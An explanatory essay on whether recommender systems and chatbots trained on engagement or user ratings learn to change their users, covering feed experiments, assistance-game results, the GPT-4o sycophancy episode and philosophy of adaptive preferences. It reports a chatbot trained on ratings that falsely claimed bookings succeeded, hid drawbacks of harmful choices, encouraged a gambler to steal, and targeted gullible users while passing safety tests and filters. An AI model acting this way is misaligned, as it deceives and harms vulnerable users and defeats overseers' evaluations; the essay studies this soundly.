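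As in the political simulation, the researchers built in the shifts, so users would have changed under any recommender. The experiment tested only whether a different training method would make them change more. The researchers also tried moving the recommenders between copies of the audience, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation.

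A platform's audience can change because users change their minds or because different people use it, so figures for its average user are poor evidence of influence. If moderate users leave a website, its average user becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to feeds at random and questioning the same people before and after, as long as similar people drop out of each group.

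### Evidence that feeds change people

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer.

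About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions than those who stayed. For example, 25.2% of the switchers considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed measurably.

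Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm led new users to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that people keep following such accounts after they turn the algorithm off. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of those who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological setting. The list of accounts a user follows is meant to show the platform what that user wants, so the record of users' preferences had changed along with some of their opinions.

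This could explain why researchers working with Meta found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election. Their experiment tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithm that may already have influenced them. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found much the same results after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

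Other evidence supports the idea that following an account can change someone's views. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which researchers gave young American adults an incentive to follow particular video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy.

Reranking a feed can also change hostility between political parties if researchers target that hostility directly. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 when the extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes down the feed, and cooled by 2.48 degrees when it moved them up. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed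 no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In a larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some moved constructive posts up, while others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect was small, but the browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

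The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes a study in which algorithmic recommendations had little effect on participants' political beliefs. Participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes, which is too short to reveal an influence that builds up over weeks.

These experiments show that the choice of feed can change what people think and whom they follow. But they measured political attitudes much more carefully than tastes, and a recommender can benefit as much from a new interest in cooking as from a new opinion.

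### Whether the changes raise engagement

A feed can change people without the change benefiting the platform. In the X experiment, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's opinions, but the change in opinions may not have caused the increase. The algorithm also showed more entertainment and more popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because they enjoyed these posts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same feed to people whose views had changed and people whose views had not, and compare their engagement.

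The evidence on hostility gives little support to the idea that changing users' opinions increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, whether they made people's feelings towards the opposing political party warmer or colder. Hostile posts also did not get more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. The differences in likes and reposts were in the direction expected if hostility attracts engagement, so a larger study might find a small effect.

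Stray and colleagues found that active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that people don't always use social media less as they become less hostile. But the new rankings also changed what people saw, which may have affected their use more than any change in their feelings.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that comes closer to measuring whether a platform's algorithm makes people like the platform more. Researchers gave some users an incentive to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others an incentive to stop using the app. Those who had turned personalisation off used Douyin less afterwards than the control group and had a more negative attitude towards it. Those who had stopped using the app showed no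 significant change in later use, so an interrupted habit alone does not seem to explain the result. Personalisation may therefore keep people liking the app, and so using it more. Alternatively, the algorithm may have made worse recommendations when users turned it back on because it was missing four weeks of information about them.

A change in the system can also cause a lasting rise in engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed earlier. Between one and five in the morning, the platform gave higher rankings to videos of celebrities encouraging users to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, total use rose by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

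Luo and colleagues think that the algorithm had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such content, so they had few chances to click on it and correct the mistake. The campaign produced those clicks, and the algorithm went on recommending related videos after the campaign ended. If so, the recommendations moved closer to what these users already liked. The researchers support this explanation with data on how feeds and responses changed for different users. Engagement alone would have risen in the same way if the campaign had given people a new taste for celebrities.

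### Whether training selected for the changes

Even if a change in users raises engagement, it may be a side effect. To show that training selected for the change, researchers would need to compare π with π′. The field experiments assigned users to different feeds, but none trained the second recommender that this comparison requires.

X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, perhaps because they got more clicks straight away. It may also have reflected the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, although Gauthier and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company. In neither case would the system have learned that users click more once they have become more conservative.

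Training is more likely to select for influence if the reward covers the period in which the influence increases engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that platforms including Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, which can take such delayed effects into account. Companies may create a similar pressure when they compare versions of an algorithm. Luo and colleagues recommend longer tests to reveal delayed effects, because standard tests measure short-term responses. But if a company keeps whichever version has the highest engagement after two months, it also favours versions that change users in ways that take weeks to raise engagement. The outer loop had the same effect in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, even though each recommender was trained only to predict the next click.

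Simulated users may make the missing comparison possible. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts a user's engagement from their history and provides a reward for training recommenders. When the researchers changed past five-star ratings to one star, the simulator predicted sharply lower interest in related items. They also let recommenders interact with the simulator for ten turns, as a first test of whether it could support training over longer horizons.

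In principle, researchers could train both recommenders in such a simulator, one with simulated users whose reactions depend on earlier recommendations and the other with that dependence removed. The result would apply to real people only if the simulator captured how recommendations change them. Its developers describe it as a useful stand-in for a reward, not as a reliable predictor of individual behaviour.

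## Reported satisfaction: language models trained on user ratings

Recommender systems learn mostly from what users do. Chatbots can also learn from what users say, because companies ask them to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But people can rate only what they know about. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, the user will probably be pleased whether or not that is true, and may not find out that it is false until long after rating the conversation. An assistant rewarded for good ratings can therefore earn them either by improving the user's situation or by only making the user believe it has improved.

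### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can have reason to hide things from a person even when its reward depends on what the person actually wants and not on a rating. In these games, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. The assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if it could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it alone, for instance by crossing out lines.

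In simple cases, the shared reward favours keeping the person informed. Suppose the assistant installs a program on a remote machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives both of them a reward of 1 if the program is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows nothing the person can't see never needs to interfere with what the person sees.

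An assistant with private knowledge can sometimes help a person by hiding information. In one example, someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software but has no way to tell them, so its best action is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. If only one of four versions works, a person choosing at random has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list and is certain to pick it from the shortened one.

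Whether this person has lost information depends on what they know about the assistant. If they know that it deletes exactly the versions that won't work, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. The researchers prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere once the person knows it. The assistant also doesn't need to delete anything if it can explain instead, though explanations take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

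An assistant may also interfere to learn what someone wants. Suppose a person cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If they are choosing between two computers without graphics processors, their choice reveals only the brand preference. By mislabelling one of the computers, the assistant can learn the more important preference and use it when scheduling later jobs. This leaves the person worse informed even if they know the assistant's policy. Letting the person and the assistant communicate removes this incentive too.

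A further incentive comes from human error. The researchers use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). A higher β means fewer mistakes, and mistakes are most common when the options are close in value. With two options that differ by v, the person picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual would reveal which setting is better and by how much. A short summary would reveal only which is better, so a reader would know only that the better setting is worth 4 on average. At β = 1, a reader of the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average gain of 3.86. A reader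 of the summary chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

This calculation does not include the manual's length. The summary helps because it makes a small choice look more important than it is, and people in this model are more careful when more is at stake. The result also depends on β. For a much more error-prone person (β = 0.1), the manual is better, by 2.60 to 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere, but they have not tested the model on people. An assistant that misjudged how often its user makes mistakes could hide information the user needed.

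In a simulated game, a person chose one of five products. The person knew one half of each product's value, and the assistant knew the other half for some of the products. The assistant could also hide products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to making the choice itself, even though it knew less than the person. As the person became more reliable, hiding many products worked less well because it made less use of what only the person knew.

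In all these cases, the assistant hides things because doing so raises the reward it shares with the person. When the reward is a rating, hiding things can raise the rating even if the person ends up worse off.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model would learn from such a reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already undergone safety training, on conversations with users played by other language models. After each conversation, a model instructed to take the user's point of view rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to give more answers like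 those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

The conversations came from 28 sub-environments across four settings. Twelve involved therapy-like conversations about problems such as gambling or anger, eight involved advice on whether to try something harmful, four involved bookings, and four involved political questions from users with different views. Another language model wrote 3,200 opening situations for each sub-environment, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

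In the booking conversations, the chatbot changed what users believed about the outcome. The booking tool always returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked for more details.

The chatbot also learned to try to change what the user wanted. After a failed attempt, it would ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This resembles the ten-hour example, since a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain that it wasn't booked. However, the booking tool never worked, so the chatbot could not get a good rating by booking the trip instead of influencing the user. The results show what it did when it couldn't provide the service, but they are little evidence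 of whether it would have lied if an honest attempt could have succeeded.

In the advice conversations, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking or stop taking their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led many more users to go ahead.

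In the therapy-like conversations, the trained chatbot earned ratings by improving users' moods and their opinions of themselves. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell for gambling money and wanted someone to say this was all right. The chatbot called the plan clever, advised her how to avoid notice, and told her she was only borrowing against future winnings. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

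Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the chatbot mostly exploited flaws in how people give ratings and did not lastingly change what they value. This distinction matters less for the booking conversations. If a user believes in a booking that does not exist, the chatbot has closed the gap by changing the user's beliefs, even though the user's preferences have not changed.

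### Targeting the users who respond

Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers reran the therapy-like conversations with a mixture of users. Some were described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The others were described as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with everyone else.

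Hypothetical ratings show why this is hard to notice. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 4, while other users rate encouragement at 2 and honest advice at 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. The last policy has the highest average and harms every susceptible user, but a developer watching the average would see only a rise of 0.1 points over honesty with everyone.

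The chatbot learned to target gullible users even when their descriptions didn't label them as gullible. In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the descriptions differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the descriptions included the word "gullible", perhaps because that word had made its responses more cautious. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

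Standard safety tests mostly did not detect the change. Training often had no effect on scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) or toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. These tests do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

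### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still using ratings as the reward. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations fell only a little. The chatbot's safety scores still improved, which made it look safer than it was.

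The other was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point scale for harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best and their benefits weren't additive.

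The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy-like and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, which made talking users out of booking the easiest way to get a good rating, and the chatbot learned to do that instead. The filter had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions described hiding errors from users as deceptive, but it often let this subtler behaviour through.

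### What simulated users leave open

The experiment's main weakness is that language models supplied the ratings. Whoever writes the instructions for a simulated user largely decides what that user will reward, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are in reality. The researchers acknowledge that real tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a chatbot needs only a few susceptible users to learn to target them. This is a good argument for the therapy-like conversations, where they tested it, but a weaker one for the advice conversations, where they didn't test it and the simulation has to get the consequences of an action right as well as the user's character.

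Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training, so the findings are not specific to one model. The harm did not depend on long-term planning, since it appeared in conversations where the chatbot had at most two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method.

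Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real raters. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer.

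### The GPT-4o update

The evidence from deployed chatbots comes from separate sources. One company trained a model partly on its users' ratings, but changed other things at the same time. Other researchers have measured how people react to flattery and how they rate it, but did not train a model on those ratings.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

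According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory of its users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The case fits the worry about ratings, but doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy the ratings caused.

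OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. The company used users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so the trial was likely to share the flaw in the reward. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when such trials look good.

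OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage advice that people soon regret. It would not discourage influence that leaves them satisfied for good, such as convincing them of a falsehood they never discover.

Live trials can also mislead without any flattery, because a chatbot affects what people ask for next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it difficult requests. It succeeds on 70% of those, and the weaker model on 30%. Each model starts with 100 users. In the second round, the better model gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while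 the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model's success rate falls to 72%, while the weaker model's is 83%, so the company may keep the weaker model.

The numbers are hypothetical, but the example extends what happened in the booking conversations. A chatbot can improve its record by leading people to ask for less. It can do this without persuading them, if its answers are so unimpressive that they never try anything hard.

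### Experiments on sycophancy with real people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In one case described by the technology news site The Decoder, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

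In the first of two experiments with people, 804 participants read about a conflict of this kind and then a chatbot's reply, which either supported the person in the story or agreed with the Reddit readers. Participants then answered as if they were that person. Those who had read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had read the other reply. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

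The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was designed to be about as sycophantic as commercial models, and another to be less so. The effects were smaller than in the first experiment but in the same direction. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. That version was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

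In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So the answers that changed real people's judgement also earned better ratings. The change in judgement may not have caused the better ratings, since participants may simply have enjoyed the agreement. A model rewarded for these ratings would learn to agree in either case. The experiments don't show whether anyone later failed to apologise, or still liked the chatbot's advice a month afterwards.

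The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. It reports that the 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

### How users rated real conversations

Anthropic has studied how everyday conversations with its chatbot, Claude, may affect users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They counted any conversation with the potential to do this, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or did next.

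Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than about software (under 1%).

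Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on Claude's confirmation. The researchers also found conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. One of them said "it wasn't me".

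Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern was similar across topics.

The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer. This is roughly what we would expect if ratings reflect only the harm that users notice. But the researchers often identified the second group by its expressions of regret, which partly explains its low ratings. The group would not include someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude.

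Real users gave these ratings, but nobody assigned the conversations at random. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The language models that classified the conversations also made mistakes, although more than 95% of their scores were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user over time.

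Potentially distorting conversations became more common among the rated ones over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not determine the cause. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the overall increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot or more likely to rate personal conversations. Outsiders can do little to check because most of the data belongs to the companies. Anthropic says that outside researchers have to rely on the companies' own analyses or on public collections that may not represent normal use. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations.

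Companies often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of relying on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a distorting reply, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples of those answers. The share of distorting answers neither rose nor fell much, so the model's scores did not favour them, as users' ratings seemed to, but did not penalise them either.

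## Whose judgement counts after a person has been changed

Users who had apparently adopted a false belief from Claude still tended to rate the conversation well. An outsider can discount such a rating because the belief is false. Approval from someone whose wants have changed is harder to discount, because wants are not true or false in the same way, and the changed person may be completely satisfied.

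### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Obeying would break her earlier instruction, and refusing would override what she wants now.

In a second version of the story, the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request.

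There is a serious case for the assistant. Alice worries less, eats what she likes and has no complaint. Anyone who objects on her behalf has to put the judgement of her former self, who no longer exists, above her present judgement. The objection also can't be that the assistant changed her, since a good teacher gives pupils new interests and a therapist tries to change how a client feels. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought that moral education should train people's desires, and public health services try to make smokers want to stop. Influence may be the main thing a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot has to offer.

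As Carroll and colleagues report, Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Alice's assistant passes this test. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can itself produce people's later approval, and suggested that they should have to approve both before and after the nudge. Alice's assistant fails that test, but so does a teacher whose pupils resisted poetry at first and later loved it.

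### Two stories with the same numbers

For a given person, let r(θ, t) be the score that the person would give to what happens at step t if they were in cognitive state θ. Each possible θ can judge a whole course of events by adding up its own scores:

r(θ, 0) + r(θ, 1) + … + r(θ, H − 1)

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy has the highest expected total score under every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have. An assistant that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist faces such a situation. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 by his original preferences and −1,000 by those he would have as a conspiracy theorist. Constantly influencing him scores −1,000 by his original preferences and 1,000 by the new ones.

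Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She also wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired, though she knows she won't welcome it.

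Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the system's actions have the same effects. Yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana and would not let the assistant convert Bob. Any formula that takes in only the scores and the effects of the actions must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them if those intuitions are right. (The researchers are less sure about Diana, since nudging someone who wants to be left alone may be paternalistic.)

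An obvious objection is that the description leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that conspiracy theories are mostly false. The researchers accept that a complete description might separate the cases, but doubt that a designer could obtain one, because systems learn preferences from what people say and do, and Bob and Diana could easily produce the same data. This is a good reason not to expect a single formula to work for an assistant that deals with every part of life. But it doesn't show that the difference between the cases is a matter of taste, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of it.

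### Adaptive preferences

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has shifted in this way to fit what is available. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them hardly justifies keeping them from him. The preface to a later edition extends Elster's argument to the extreme case in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Any action would then satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences would give no guidance.

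Unlike the fox, Alice had healthy food within reach. Even so, the argument means that her assistant can't use her contentment to justify the soothing, because the soothing produced it. This doesn't prove that the soothing was wrong, because a grateful pupil's approval of their teaching also comes from that teaching.

Elster does not object to what he calls character planning, in which people recognise that an option is closed to them and deliberately learn to want something else. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that this is different from sour grapes but thinks Elster never explains why. The fault in sour grapes cannot simply be that the change is unconscious, since people also become hungry or sleepy without consciously deciding to, and there is nothing wrong with that.

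Asking whether people approve of their own desires doesn't help either. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her reluctance may be more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Likewise, an assistant could teach Alice to be ashamed of fussing about her health, and she would then approve of her new indifference.

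Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains them. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Someone who plans their own character, by contrast, knows why their wants are changing.

To apply this test to Alice, suppose the assistant told her that it reassures people because reassured people report more satisfaction. If knowing this would end her new calm, the influence was covert. But a pupil can learn why the teacher chose a book and still like it. The test gives a reason to treat manipulation and teaching differently even when the scores are the same. However, it covers only how the change came about. An assistant might soothe Alice openly, with her full understanding, and her health would suffer just as much.

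Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that they are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general and has changed his mind only about these. Alice would be in a similar position if she still urged her brother to watch his diet for reasons that apply equally to her. But the assistant could remove the inconsistency by persuading her that nobody's diet matters, so judging by coherence alone would favour the more thorough influence.

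Kanwal and Tran require people's changing preferences to stay coherent, survive reflection, rest on good evidence and remain within limits that guard against manipulation. The evidence requirement would stop an assistant from making Alice's preferences coherent by misleading her about food. The reflection requirement is harder to apply, since the worried Alice and the soothed Alice might both reflect carefully and disagree.

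### Desires created in order to be satisfied

The fox now wants less, but a system can also benefit by giving people new desires that it can easily meet. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. Each morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once. The injections and the desire are neither pleasant nor painful, as long as you take the drug within an hour. You would rather not become an addict and will always regret becoming one, but these wishes are weaker than your desire each morning.

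Parfit calls a theory of welfare summative if it adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the unsatisfied ones. Suppose each morning's satisfied desire counts for 10 and the unsatisfied wish not to be an addict counts for 100 in total. By the eleventh morning, a summative theory implies that the injection has done you good. Real-time reward likewise favours converting Bob, because enough small gains outweigh any fixed loss at the start.

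Parfit shows that we cannot exclude every desire that people would rather not have. People in great pain want the pain to stop, but would rather not have that desire, because they would rather not be in pain. If their desire did not count, pain could not be bad for them.

Parfit therefore prefers theories that count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. The addict prefers a life without addiction, both before the first injection and afterwards. Counting only global preferences gives the right answer about the drug but does not settle Alice's case, because the soothed Alice may be glad of her life as a whole.

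Parfit also proposes a way to settle such conflicts. Suppose you could spend an evening reading *King Lear* or at a party, and would regret neither choice. If you would be very glad to have stayed in to read but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in gives you the better evening. This is sensible when nobody is trying to influence how glad you will be. Applied to Alice, it would favour whichever assistant left her most enthusiastic, even if that assistant had made her enthusiastic about hamburgers.

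Whether the assistant lied may also matter. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about their own life, deceiving people who want not to be deceived is bad for them even if they never find out. On Objective List theories, deception and manipulation are bad for people whatever they want. On either view, it can be bad for Alice if the assistant told her that her diet was safe when it was not. If the assistant said only true things, chosen to calm her, it might not have deceived her, but it may still have manipulated her.

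### Instructions from a former self

Alice foresaw that she might change her mind and told the assistant to ignore the change if she did. In the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes desires like hers, which are meant to hold whatever the person later feels, from desires that are conditional on their own persistence. For example, if you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then.

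Parfit doubts that a desire keeps its force after a person has lost it, even if the desire was unconditional. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He no longer wants to be a poet, though he thinks no less of poetry, and he finds it hard to believe that his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. If he is right, the soothed Alice may have no reason of her own to keep to her diet for the sake of the earlier Alice who asked for it.

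How a desire disappeared also matters. Parfit thinks that people can usually ignore a desire that depended on values they have since rejected, unless the change was a corruption. He gives no general way to recognise corruption, and he does not think people are generally more likely to grow wiser than to grow less wise. Alice's case is an exception if the assistant corrupted her judgement, but the assistant's defenders would deny that it did.

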